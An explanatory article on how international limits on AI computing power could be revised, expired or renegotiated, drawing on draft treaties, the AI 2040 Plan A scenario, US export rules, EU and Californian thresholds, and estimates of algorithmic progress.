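# Revising, expiring and renegotiating international compute quotas

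## What is a compute quota, and which parts of it can change?

An international compute quota would be a limit, agreed among states, on how much computing power each may hold or use for artificial intelligence. The members would set a total and then divide it. No such quota exists today, but researchers have proposed several kinds of international limit on AI computing. Any division of a total would start to go out of date soon after signing, because economies grow at different speeds, chips improve, and countries without large data centres build them. A quota agreement therefore needs a way to change its numbers, which states would examine closely before deciding whether to sign.

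### What compute is, and why states might limit it

"Compute" means computing power, but a treaty would have to distinguish between two senses of the word. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, separates the hardware (chips and the machinery around them) from the amount of calculation a task takes. That amount is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetical step. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The article likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second would be the car's speed. A government that agrees to limit its stock of hardware makes a very different commitment from one that agrees to limit the calculation used for any one task.

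Developers use compute to train a model and then to run it for users, which is called inference. A single chatbot answer takes far less compute than training, but for a system with hundreds of millions of users, total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to the same article. A limit on all the AI chips in a country would therefore restrict the ordinary use of AI as well as the development of new models.

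Compute quotas target hardware because it is easier to monitor and control than the other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects. A seller can refuse a buyer, outsiders can spot a large data centre, and inspectors can count the chips inside it.

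Most of the world's frontier AI chips can be traced to their owners, but the rest are harder to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the others to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Inspectors with a right of entry should do better than outsiders who work from company accounts and photographs.

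Compute is also expensive, which keeps the number of large holders small. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives reported cloud computing bills for 2025 of $16.3 billion at OpenAI and $6.8 billion at Anthropic. Very few firms can make the hardware. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The lithography machines used to make those chips come from one Dutch company, ASML. Shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to researchers writing in Mint (*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*), so the machines would be hard to smuggle.

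Ownership is nearly as concentrated as production. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the United States' share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about three-quarters and China's at 15%. Five American companies owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025. A deal would need few signatories to cover most of the chips, but it would start from a very unequal division of them.

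### Cap, share, quota and training threshold

The cap is the total amount of compute that all members together may hold or use. A share is the percentage of the cap that belongs to one state. A state's quota is the amount it is permitted, calculated by multiplying its share by the cap. Sastry and colleagues write that compute policy could be used, among other things, to change the overall pace of AI progress and to redistribute AI development across countries. A quota system would do the first through the cap and the second through the shares.

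A training threshold limits the compute of a single training run, whoever carries it out, and a state can respect its quota while breaking a threshold. An H100 performs at most 1,979 trillion operations a second in the 8-bit number format that AI developers now commonly use. At that peak rate, 10,000 of them would perform 10<sup>23</sup> operations in under an hour and a half. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty whose FLOP limits a technical body could adjust, would forbid further training of existing models above that level. A country using only a tenth of its quota could exceed this limit within hours. A country could also hold far more chips than its quota allows and never train a large model.

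The European Union's AI Act already contains a training threshold, and so did an executive order of President Biden's until President Trump revoked it. These thresholds trigger duties such as reporting and testing, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains, but they don't ration compute.

Another kind of limit restricts how a company uses its compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies use a smaller share of their compute for research that makes models more capable. In its example, the share falls from 66% to 20%. A company could comply even if its total compute grew every month, whereas a national quota fixes the total and leaves its use open.

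International compute quotas exist only as proposals. Proposals for international compute governance "remain at the conceptual or early negotiation stage", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Diplomacy since then has focused on other issues. After the American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, which also quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Neither article mentions a limit on compute. American export controls do restrict which chips China can buy, but the US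 sets them alone and accepts no limit on its own compute.

Evidence on how quotas age therefore has to come from other fields where states divide a total among themselves, such as capital at the International Monetary Fund, dues at the United Nations, fish, oil and greenhouse gases.

### Three states and 100 units

In a hypothetical example, three states, A, B and C, agree on a cap of 100 units of compute, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% respectively. The table gives their quotas at the start and after three possible revisions.

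| Revision | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: cap 100, shares 50/30/20 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Cap rises to 120, shares constant | 60 | 36 | 24 | 120 |
| Five points of share move from A to B, cap constant | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |
| Cap rises to 120 and five points move from A to B | 54 | 42 | 24 | 120 |

Raising the cap from 100 to 120 gives every state a fifth more compute if shares stay the same. Moving five percentage points of share from A to B while the cap stays at 100 takes five units from A, which may have to switch off or hand over machines it has paid for. A change in members' shares, rather than in the total, is called a realignment. A therefore has reason to vote for a higher cap and against this realignment.

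This contrast is less clear when the cap is rising, for two reasons. First, realignment hurts less. Once the cap passes about 111 units, A can drop to a 45% share and still keep all 50 of its units. A may still be dissatisfied, since its old share would have given it more, but giving up growth is easier than giving up chips. Second, a proportional rise widens the gaps in units. At a cap of 120, A's lead over B grows from 20 units to 24. B has gained if it cares mainly about what its own hospitals and companies can run, but it may think it has lost if it regards A as a military rival.

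### What can go out of date

The cap can become too loose or too tight, because members may learn that AI is more or less dangerous than they thought. It can also become too loose as better algorithms let the same chips do more. (Analysts call physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency "effective compute".) Shares become outdated when states change relative to one another. If C's economy doubled while A's stood still, C might come to see the 20% share it had gladly accepted at the start as unfairly small.

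The unit of measurement is less obvious, and revising it can have the same effect as a realignment without being called one. A quota on hardware needs a way to add up different kinds of chips, usually the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion operations a second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100, so a million of them count as about 656,000.

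These figures are specifications on paper, and actual performance also depends on a chip's memory, bandwidth and software reliability. Epoch AI describes its conversions as approximate, and most accurate for training. Suppose all of B's 30 units are chips that perform worse in use than their specifications suggest, and the members adopt a fairer formula that reduces the count for those chips by a tenth. B now holds 27 units and may install three more. Its share is still 30%, but its real computing power can grow by a ninth while A's and C's cannot. Experts might regard that as a technical correction, but A's government probably wouldn't.

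The US government uses another unit, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers* describes a planned American rule for data centres above 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 750 H100s. Some proposals use measures other than compute. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

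Besides a unit, a quota needs a rule for deciding which country each machine counts against. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. If a company from country A owns a data centre in country B and rents it to a developer in country C, the machines could count against any of the three quotas. Switching the rule from ownership to location would immediately shift large amounts of compute between national totals, even if no chips moved.

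Membership is the last of the four. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines an agreement among the NATO countries and China, and assumes that some states outside it would have a smaller but still appreciable ability to build frontier AI. One of these states might later want to join. If a newcomer, D, receives 10% of an unchanged cap and the other shares shrink in proportion, A falls to 45 units, B to 27 and C to 18. Raising the cap to 110 and giving D the extra 10 units would leave the founders' shares intact, but would allow more compute in the world than they had agreed to. The founders could also set aside part of the cap from the beginning as a new entrant reserve. If C instead leaves the agreement with its 20 units, the cap that still binds A and B no longer covers every state that matters.

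### How the numbers could change

Finke observes that proposals for limiting AI contain little on how the limits would loosen or end, and most of the options they do include concern a common ceiling on training. Dividing a total among states also requires deciding how much each state gets. There are four methods of revision, and an agreement could use different ones for different parts.

Under scheduled review, the members meet at fixed intervals, say every five years, and decide whether to adopt new numbers. They can keep the old ones, so A, B and C might hold three reviews in a row and leave the shares at 50, 30 and 20 each time.

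Indexation updates quotas automatically, using a formula and new data. The formula could set the cap, for instance by raising it 2% a year, or the shares, for instance by following each state's part of the group's population or national income. Members then argue over the formula at the start. They may also argue over the data, since each state has a stake in the statistics that determine its quota.

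Under expiry and renegotiation, a sunset clause ends the quotas on a set date unless the members renew them. Finke considers a fixed term that ends with a conference where the signatories vote on an extension. Because the existing division doesn't continue automatically, a state that dislikes its share can decline to renew on the old terms, and so can a state that never liked the agreement.

In delegated technical change, governments authorise a specialist body to alter certain numbers without seeking their consent each time. Finke discusses a council of experts whose approval would allow a limit to rise, and warns that governments could see disagreement with such a council as a loss of sovereignty. The conversion table between chip types seems suitable for delegation, within bounds, because new chips arrive constantly and much of the work is measurement. National shares seem unsuitable because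 no engineer can determine that B deserves 35%.

Any of these methods can fail. The review may end without a vote, the data for the formula may never arrive, the treaty may near its expiry date with the delegations still far apart, or the technical body may deadlock. Every design therefore needs a fifth element, a default rule that applies if members fail to agree on a revision. Suppose that changing the shares requires everyone's consent and B asks A for five points. If the old quotas continue by default, A can refuse and keep its 50 units for as long as B remains a member. If all quotas lapse by default, A's refusal would leave B and C free to build whatever they can afford. A might still refuse if it expects to outbuild them both. A state's outside option is what it could expect outside the agreement, and under a lapse rule the bargaining depends largely on who has the better outside option.

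## What do existing proposals say about changing their own limits?

Researchers have drafted two treaties that would limit AI training, and both include ways to change the limit. Both set a single training threshold for all countries, so neither needs a way to revise national quotas. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026, gives countries separate limits, as did an American export rule that the Trump administration scrapped in May 2025.

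### Yearly review in Miotti's treaty

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023, revised 2025) proposes that states ban any AI system whose development takes more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and regulate systems above 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Despite its title, the treaty would not limit a country's total compute, so a country could train a thousand models, each just below the upper threshold.

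Under Article III, the members would meet in Geneva a year after the treaty took effect, and at least once a year after that, to review the upper threshold. Miotti expects the threshold to fall, because better algorithms let developers build a dangerous system with less compute. But the treaty has no voting rule for setting a new threshold, and no default rule if the members disagree. The old threshold would presumably stay in force, which would suit any member that wanted to keep it high.

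Article VI makes an international agency responsible for adjusting both thresholds. The agency could also lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely. But the members would promise only to negotiate in good faith to create this agency. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so two countries could spend years under a threshold that nobody had clear authority to change.

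The unit of compute is also a problem, because Miotti counts only 32-bit operations as FLOP, whereas AI developers now commonly use 8-bit arithmetic. Read literally, the definition would exclude almost all the computation in a training run that used 8-bit numbers throughout. The yearly conference could discuss this, but the treaty has no procedure for amending its definitions.

### Emergency changes in the MIRI draft

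The second treaty has a fuller procedure for changing its limits. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. A technical body would propose changes to these thresholds, and an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would decide on them by consensus.

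The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting for the Council would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Without this power, a threshold that had become too high could let a dangerous run finish before the Council met, since 10,000 H100s at peak speed would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 14 hours.

Suppose researchers discover a much more efficient way to train models, and the head of the technical body cuts the limit from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Developers have to stop any run above the new limit that day. If China withholds its consent, the limit goes back to 10<sup>24</sup> thirty days later, even if the US supports the cut. This rule protects both governments from a technical body that oversteps, but here it would restore the old limit while the more efficient training method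 was still available.

The MIRI draft allows the Council to grow and says that other states with power over AI development might join it. The draft also aims to keep the agreement flexible by limiting how many parties must agree to modify it. These aims conflict under a consensus rule, because every new Council member could block a change.

The agreement would also restrict research on AI algorithms that brings superintelligence closer, to keep its thresholds from going out of date. If the restrictions worked, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would yield roughly the same capability for longer, and the Council would have less to revise. The drafters don't assume complete success, and they warn that advances in AI development methods could make the agreement less effective.

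### What a lower threshold would cost, and who could leave

Lowering the threshold would disrupt the use of existing AI systems far more under Miotti's treaty than under the MIRI draft, because Miotti would ban possessing and using systems above the threshold as well as developing them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose training took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, would be illegal from the first day. Each later cut would outlaw more models that companies had already built and that hospitals or schools might already rely on, so a government with many such models would have good reason to resist further cuts.

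The MIRI draft prohibits only new training above the threshold and is meant to preserve people's access to current AI applications. That should make a cut to the threshold easier to accept, but it also favours countries that trained their models early, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. A country that already had a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could keep running it, while a country without one couldn't train an equivalent.

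Neither treaty has an end date. MIRI's treaty provides for a review conference every three years and lets a member leave with twelve months' notice. Miotti's requires six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that have jeopardised the country's "supreme interests". The statement wouldn't be much of an obstacle, because each country would judge for itself whether such events had occurred.

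A country could also use its years of membership to prepare for leaving. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text that accompanies the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses this problem in its trade rules. Sales of AI chips to member states would be presumed approved, but sales of chipmaking machines would not, because chips last only a few years and a factory can keep producing them for much longer. The annotations warn of a country that joins, builds up its own chip industry and then withdraws. The same worry would apply to compute quotas, since a larger quota would probably improve how well a country could do outside the agreement, particularly if the country could use it to develop its own supply of chips.

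### National caps in *AI 2040: Plan A*

Plan A is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence. The group offers Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that the group puts the chance of anything like it happening at between 3% and 15%. In the scenario, the US and China make a deal in 2029, and most other countries soon join them in a body called the Consortium. Each side sends inspectors to the other's data centres. All new training stops at first, then resumes in 2030 with almost all AI research open to view.

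Plan A contains something like a compute quota. The Consortium countries agree to limit growth in their compute production to fourfold a year, and the US has a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, give a lower limit of one doubling a year, which they say nations enforce through "compute cap-and-trade". The project has revised the scenario several times since July, so the two figures may come from different versions or different years.

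The basis for dividing compute between the US and China is much less clear. Neither the project's announcement nor *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), an overview by a contributor to the scenario, gives a split. Alexander describes a ceiling on AI capabilities that both countries raise "at the same rate at the same time", but this limits how capable models may be, and one country could still have many more chips to run them on than the other.

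If all quotas grew at the same rate, each country's share would stay fixed without further negotiation. But at fourfold growth a year, an American lead of 20 units would become 320 after two years. The starting figures would therefore matter a great deal, because a country that thought its baseline too low could never catch up by waiting.

In Alexander's example, the American economy grows 150% a year and China's grows 100%. After a decade, the ratio of America's economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start, and America "could easily crush its rival". In Plan A, the two countries respond by confining AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor. Limiting growth prevents a new imbalance, but a country that starts behind may see the limit as a way to keep it behind.

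Trading could shift compute between countries without changing their shares. If China needed more and the US had permits to spare, China might buy them. Both governments would have to allow permits to cross the border, and a country that feared its rival's AI might refuse to sell at any price. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) also proposes a trading system, but it mainly addresses energy use and the high cost of AI research for academics and small companies, and isn't meant to keep the peace between rival states.

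Plan A is more specific about money. Fees for compute and robot permits pay for a "citizen's dividend". Hamamoto reports that it starts at $45,000 per American in 2032, while people elsewhere receive an average of $1,200. By 2035 the amounts are about $1 million and $9,000, so the ratio rises from nearly 40:1 to more than 100:1. Plan A describes this gap as a concession to political reality and doesn't present it as fair. Other governments might well demand a larger share of the proceeds, or larger quotas, once they saw those figures.

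The Consortium would presumably settle such a demand the way it bans training practices, which its members do when a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider a practice unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the scenario, objects that this describes an informed use of force, not an agreement. Plan A's team had debated how much structure to impose and chose to let nations handle problems case by case. That seems reasonable for a scenario, since nobody can foresee every dispute, but a state deciding whether to accept a quota would want to know how it could get the number changed. Weighting by clout also favours states that are already strong.

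Countries other than the US and China would have little say. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to AI and some of the wealth it creates. He thinks their participation isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI on its own. Even if that is true when the deal begins, it may not be ten years later.

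*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* sets one clear trigger in advance for changing what the limits cover. Consumer hardware, such as gaming computers, would be exempt at first. If its production seemed likely to reach about twice current levels, the members might extend cap-and-trade to it or require designs that can't train AI.

Plan A also provides for a breakdown of the deal. Hamamoto explains that the US would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each country's data centres are near its rival's forces. If the deal collapsed, China would destroy its compute in Canada before the Americans could seize it, and the US would do the same in Mongolia, so neither side could keep everything it had built under the agreement. A quota based on location would make little sense under this arrangement, since China's largest data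 centres might count towards Canada's quota.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that an American president could deliver what the scenario requires, because private companies own the data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and the courts decide property claims. His objection is especially strong for a reduction in the American quota. The president would have to make companies switch off or sell equipment that had cost them billions, and they would probably sue.

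### The American rule that gave countries chip allowances

The AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was the closest any government has come to a legal compute quota by country. It was a unilateral export control that limited how many advanced chips US companies could sell to other countries.

The rule put countries in three groups, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* compares to first class, coach and no ticket. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Every other country had an allowance of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) to last through 2027. That was enough for about 50,000 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, or fewer faster chips.

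India and Luxembourg got the same allowance, although India has about two thousand times as many people. A country could obtain more chips by meeting American conditions:

- A government that aligned its export controls and technology security with those of the US could double its allowance.
- A company that met American security standards could become a "verified end user" and buy chips outside the country's allowance. Its own limit rose in scheduled steps to about 320,000 advanced chips over two years.
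- A large American cloud company could get a general approval to build abroad. It could place up to 7% of its AI computing capacity in any one of these countries, but had to keep at least half in the US.

The allowance of 50,000 chips was a starting point. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and didn't count against it, and one approved company could bring in more than six times the allowance. A country's total depended on how far its government and companies accepted American rules, not on its economic growth or its need for AI.

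Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that the US wanted to keep its dominant position in frontier training and to make other countries dependent on American AI before China could offer them enough chips. The second aim helps explain the generous exceptions. It also shows the weakness of the allowances, because countries would accept them only while they couldn't buy chips elsewhere. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that countries with limited access would turn to China.

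Europeans objected because the groups divided the EU's single market, with ten member states in the first group and seventeen in the second. A company could buy freely in Germany but face a cap across the border in Poland. CSIS adds that cloud companies choose sites for cheap power, easy construction and financial incentives, which would draw them to some of the countries Washington wanted to restrict.

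The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. It argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The allowances therefore never operated, and there is no record of a country using the conditions to earn a larger one. Any government that had begun changing its laws to double its allowance would have wasted the effort, which shows how insecure a unilateral quota is.

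In January 2026 the US adopted a different kind of limit for China, set by a formula. For each type of chip, China may receive at most half as many as American customers have bought for use in the US. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, gives the example of Nvidia's H200. Nvidia had sold an estimated two million, so if 85% went to American customers, China could buy up to 850,000.

This rule is a form of indexation because China's ceiling for a chip rises with American purchases of it. But American buyers had largely moved on from H200s to better chips, so the ceiling for that model had almost stopped rising. The formula therefore raises China's ceiling mainly for chips that Americans still want. If China agreed to such a rule in a treaty, American companies' purchases would determine its quota.

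The Commerce Department also drafted a rule that would have varied the level of review for chip exports with the amount of compute. According to Fudan University, the rule never took effect, though it alarmed parts of the American industry.

### Changing thresholds under EU and Californian law

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are ordinary laws, not treaties, but they specify more precisely than Miotti's proposal how to revise a training threshold.

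The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The European Commission can change this threshold when algorithms or hardware improve. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal.

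California's threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including the one that sets this threshold. Only the legislature can adopt its recommendations, so the threshold stays the same unless lawmakers act.

If the political bodies do nothing, a technical change under the EU's procedure stands, but an emergency change under the MIRI draft lapses. The EU rule is better for keeping a number up to date, but the US and China would be unlikely to accept it for a limit that affected their security. Each country would worry that the technical body might make a harmful change while the country's objections were still being processed.

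### Why drafters say so little about shares

These texts generally explain how to change thresholds but neglect national shares, though Miotti's treaty is vague about thresholds too. The two treaties have no shares to revise because they apply one limit to everybody. The Diffusion rule, however, had detailed conditions for increasing a country's allowance. Neither the treaties nor the American rules offer a way for a country to claim a larger share because its economy has grown, or a way to decide which other country should give up some of its own.

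More recent work hasn't filled the gap. The AI Futures Project followed Plan A with tentative ideas for domestic regulation in August 2026 and a one-page policy summary in September. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the US and China use their AI talks to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. These would be useful foundations for a quota agreement, since nobody would accept a limit they couldn't check, but they leave the division of compute for later.

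Drafters may have avoided the subject because the obvious ways of dividing compute give such different results. If the US and China divided a cap in proportion to their existing AI supercomputer performance, the US would get 83%, compared with about 20% if they divided it by population. A training threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP lets both governments accept the same limit without arguing over shares.

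## How quickly do better chips and algorithms make a quota obsolete?

A country with a fixed quota of 50 units could do more with it every year. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, and chipmakers keep fitting more computing power into each chip. Better algorithms are the harder problem for a treaty, because members can choose a unit that offsets most of the improvement in chips, but they can't detect a better algorithm by counting hardware.

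### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures that efficiency relative to an older method. If a new technique reaches the same capability with a third of the training compute, efficiency has tripled, and a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP achieves what would once have taken 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. "Algorithmic" efficiency here includes gains from better training data, which may account for much of the total.

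*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms supply the rest. A cap counted in H100-equivalents would restrain the first two factors, but algorithms would keep improving after every member had reached its limit. Cheaper chips and bigger budgets would only bring a country to its limit sooner. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so countries could reach their limits quickly.

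### How fast algorithms improve

The usual estimate is that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds. Ho and other researchers derived this figure in 2024 from language models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year.

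In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a central estimate of six. They used scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, then assumed that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute and *b* is the quality of its algorithms and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. It averaged 0.168. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six.

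The answer depends heavily on *k*. Two generations of Meta's Llama models gave yearly gains of five and four times, but a third generation gave 20 times, and the full range was from one (no progress) to 50. The method also assumes that a better algorithm helps small and large training runs equally.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method and gets much higher figures. For each level of performance on a composite index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average. Some of the lines rest on only two or three models, and one implies a 30,000-fold fall. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between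 two-fold and 200-fold.

A critic argued in the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that its method overstates progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. But the critic also predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold within a year, so the critic's view wasn't very different from the article's.

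The newest estimate, from Tadepalli (2026), is among the lowest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines four earlier results into a rate of about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Half the weight goes to an estimate that inference efficiency is improving about 3.2 times a year. The inference rate is more relevant to a cap on hardware, because a country's chips would be used much of the time to run models for users. A training threshold weakens at the rate for training.

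Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of two to 50 times. It cautions that this guess might change from day to day.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figures describe catch-up, the decline in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Catch-up includes distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it can't by itself produce a new one. Members should therefore use the catch-up rate if they want to stop a known dangerous capability from spreading. To prevent the first superintelligence, they need the rate of progress at the frontier, which may be slower and is harder to measure.

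Progress also varies by task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) examined about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. On four of six benchmarks, the relationship between pre-training compute and the best attainable score in earlier models still held for later ones. In mathematics, the best attainable score for a given amount of compute kept rising. The four stable results are hard to reconcile with a 16-fold yearly gain on every kind of task, though models that have nearly mastered a benchmark have little room to improve their scores on it.

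### How long a limit stays accurate

Suppose the members set a training threshold because they consider everything below it safe. If efficiency grows *g* times a year, the same threshold allows *g*<sup>t</sup> times as much effective compute after *t* years. To keep that drift below a factor *d*, the members need *g*<sup>T</sup> to be no more than *d*, so the longest interval between revisions, in years, is

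*T* = ln *d* / ln *g*.

The table applies the formula to members who will tolerate a doubling (*d* = 2) and adds the drift over a three-year cycle.

| Source of estimate | Yearly gain (*g*) | Longest interval | Drift over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 9 months | 16 times |
| Ho's 2024 study | 3 | 7.6 months | 27 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 4.6 months | 216 times |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 3.6 months | 1,000 times |
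| MIRI, median | 16 | 3 months | about 4,100 times |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 2 months | 216,000 times |

Even members who tolerated a tenfold drift would have to revise the threshold after 25 months at *g* = 3 and after 15 months at *g* = 6. The MIRI draft's conferences, held every three years, would be too infrequent at either rate, which is presumably why the draft also allows thirty-day emergency changes.

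The interval has to include the time between measuring progress and enforcing the new limit. If effective compute grew sixfold a year (*g* = 6), it would grow by a factor of 2.4 during the six months EU lawmakers can take to object to a new threshold.

The formula assumes that progress is steady and that members want to hold effective compute constant. It also assumes that *g* stays the same after the treaty takes effect, which is doubtful because the treaty might slow progress in two ways.

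Governments could deliberately lower *g* by restricting research. The MIRI draft would do this, and would back up its restrictions by having monitors check that larger permitted runs use only algorithms that predate the agreement. If such rules cut *g* from 6 to 1.5, the interval would lengthen from 4.6 months to about 20. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) says governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He suggests regular interviews with researchers, but a government could run a secret programme, and restrictions on people would matter much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

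The limit on compute might also slow algorithmic progress even without restrictions on research, because some algorithms help more at larger scales. In one set of experiments, switching from an older design to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave a 6-fold efficiency gain at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and a 26-fold gain at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Tadepalli cites an analysis by the same researchers of a 6,930-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of 2.6, or about 9% a year, didn't depend on scale. If only that part continued once training runs stopped growing, a threshold would take nearly eight years to become outdated by a factor of two, and a conference every three years to revise it would be ample.

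Members would be unwise to count on this. The experiments didn't test better data or later stages of training, and Epoch AI notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute. But the finding is a good reason to measure *g* again once a limit is in force, because almost all published estimates come from years when developers were free to scale up.

### Setting the threshold low to allow for drift

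The MIRI drafters chose 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP partly because they expected algorithms to improve during the year or two before an agreement took effect. They would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can be sure what a model can do until it has been trained, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would require, either. The drafters therefore set the limit below the training compute of models they considered safe, accepting that the world would lose some useful AI.

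A low threshold is harder to police. Inspectors are more likely to notice 100,000 chips working on a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP than 1,000 chips working on one of 10<sup>24</sup>. The draft also leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is slow enough to discourage most people. But if efficiency grew sixfold in a year, the same chips could then match that run's result in four months.

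Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this problem unless members also monitored smaller clusters, which would cost more and be more intrusive. Barnett warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Periodic revision can keep a threshold useful for some years, but perhaps not indefinitely.

### Why the cap and the shares need different clocks

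If everyone gets an algorithm that makes training six times as efficient, A, B and C can do as much training with their quotas of 50, 30 and 20 units as they could previously have done with 300, 180 and 120. A still has half of the total. The members may need to tighten the cap or the training threshold, but they have no new reason to argue about shares.

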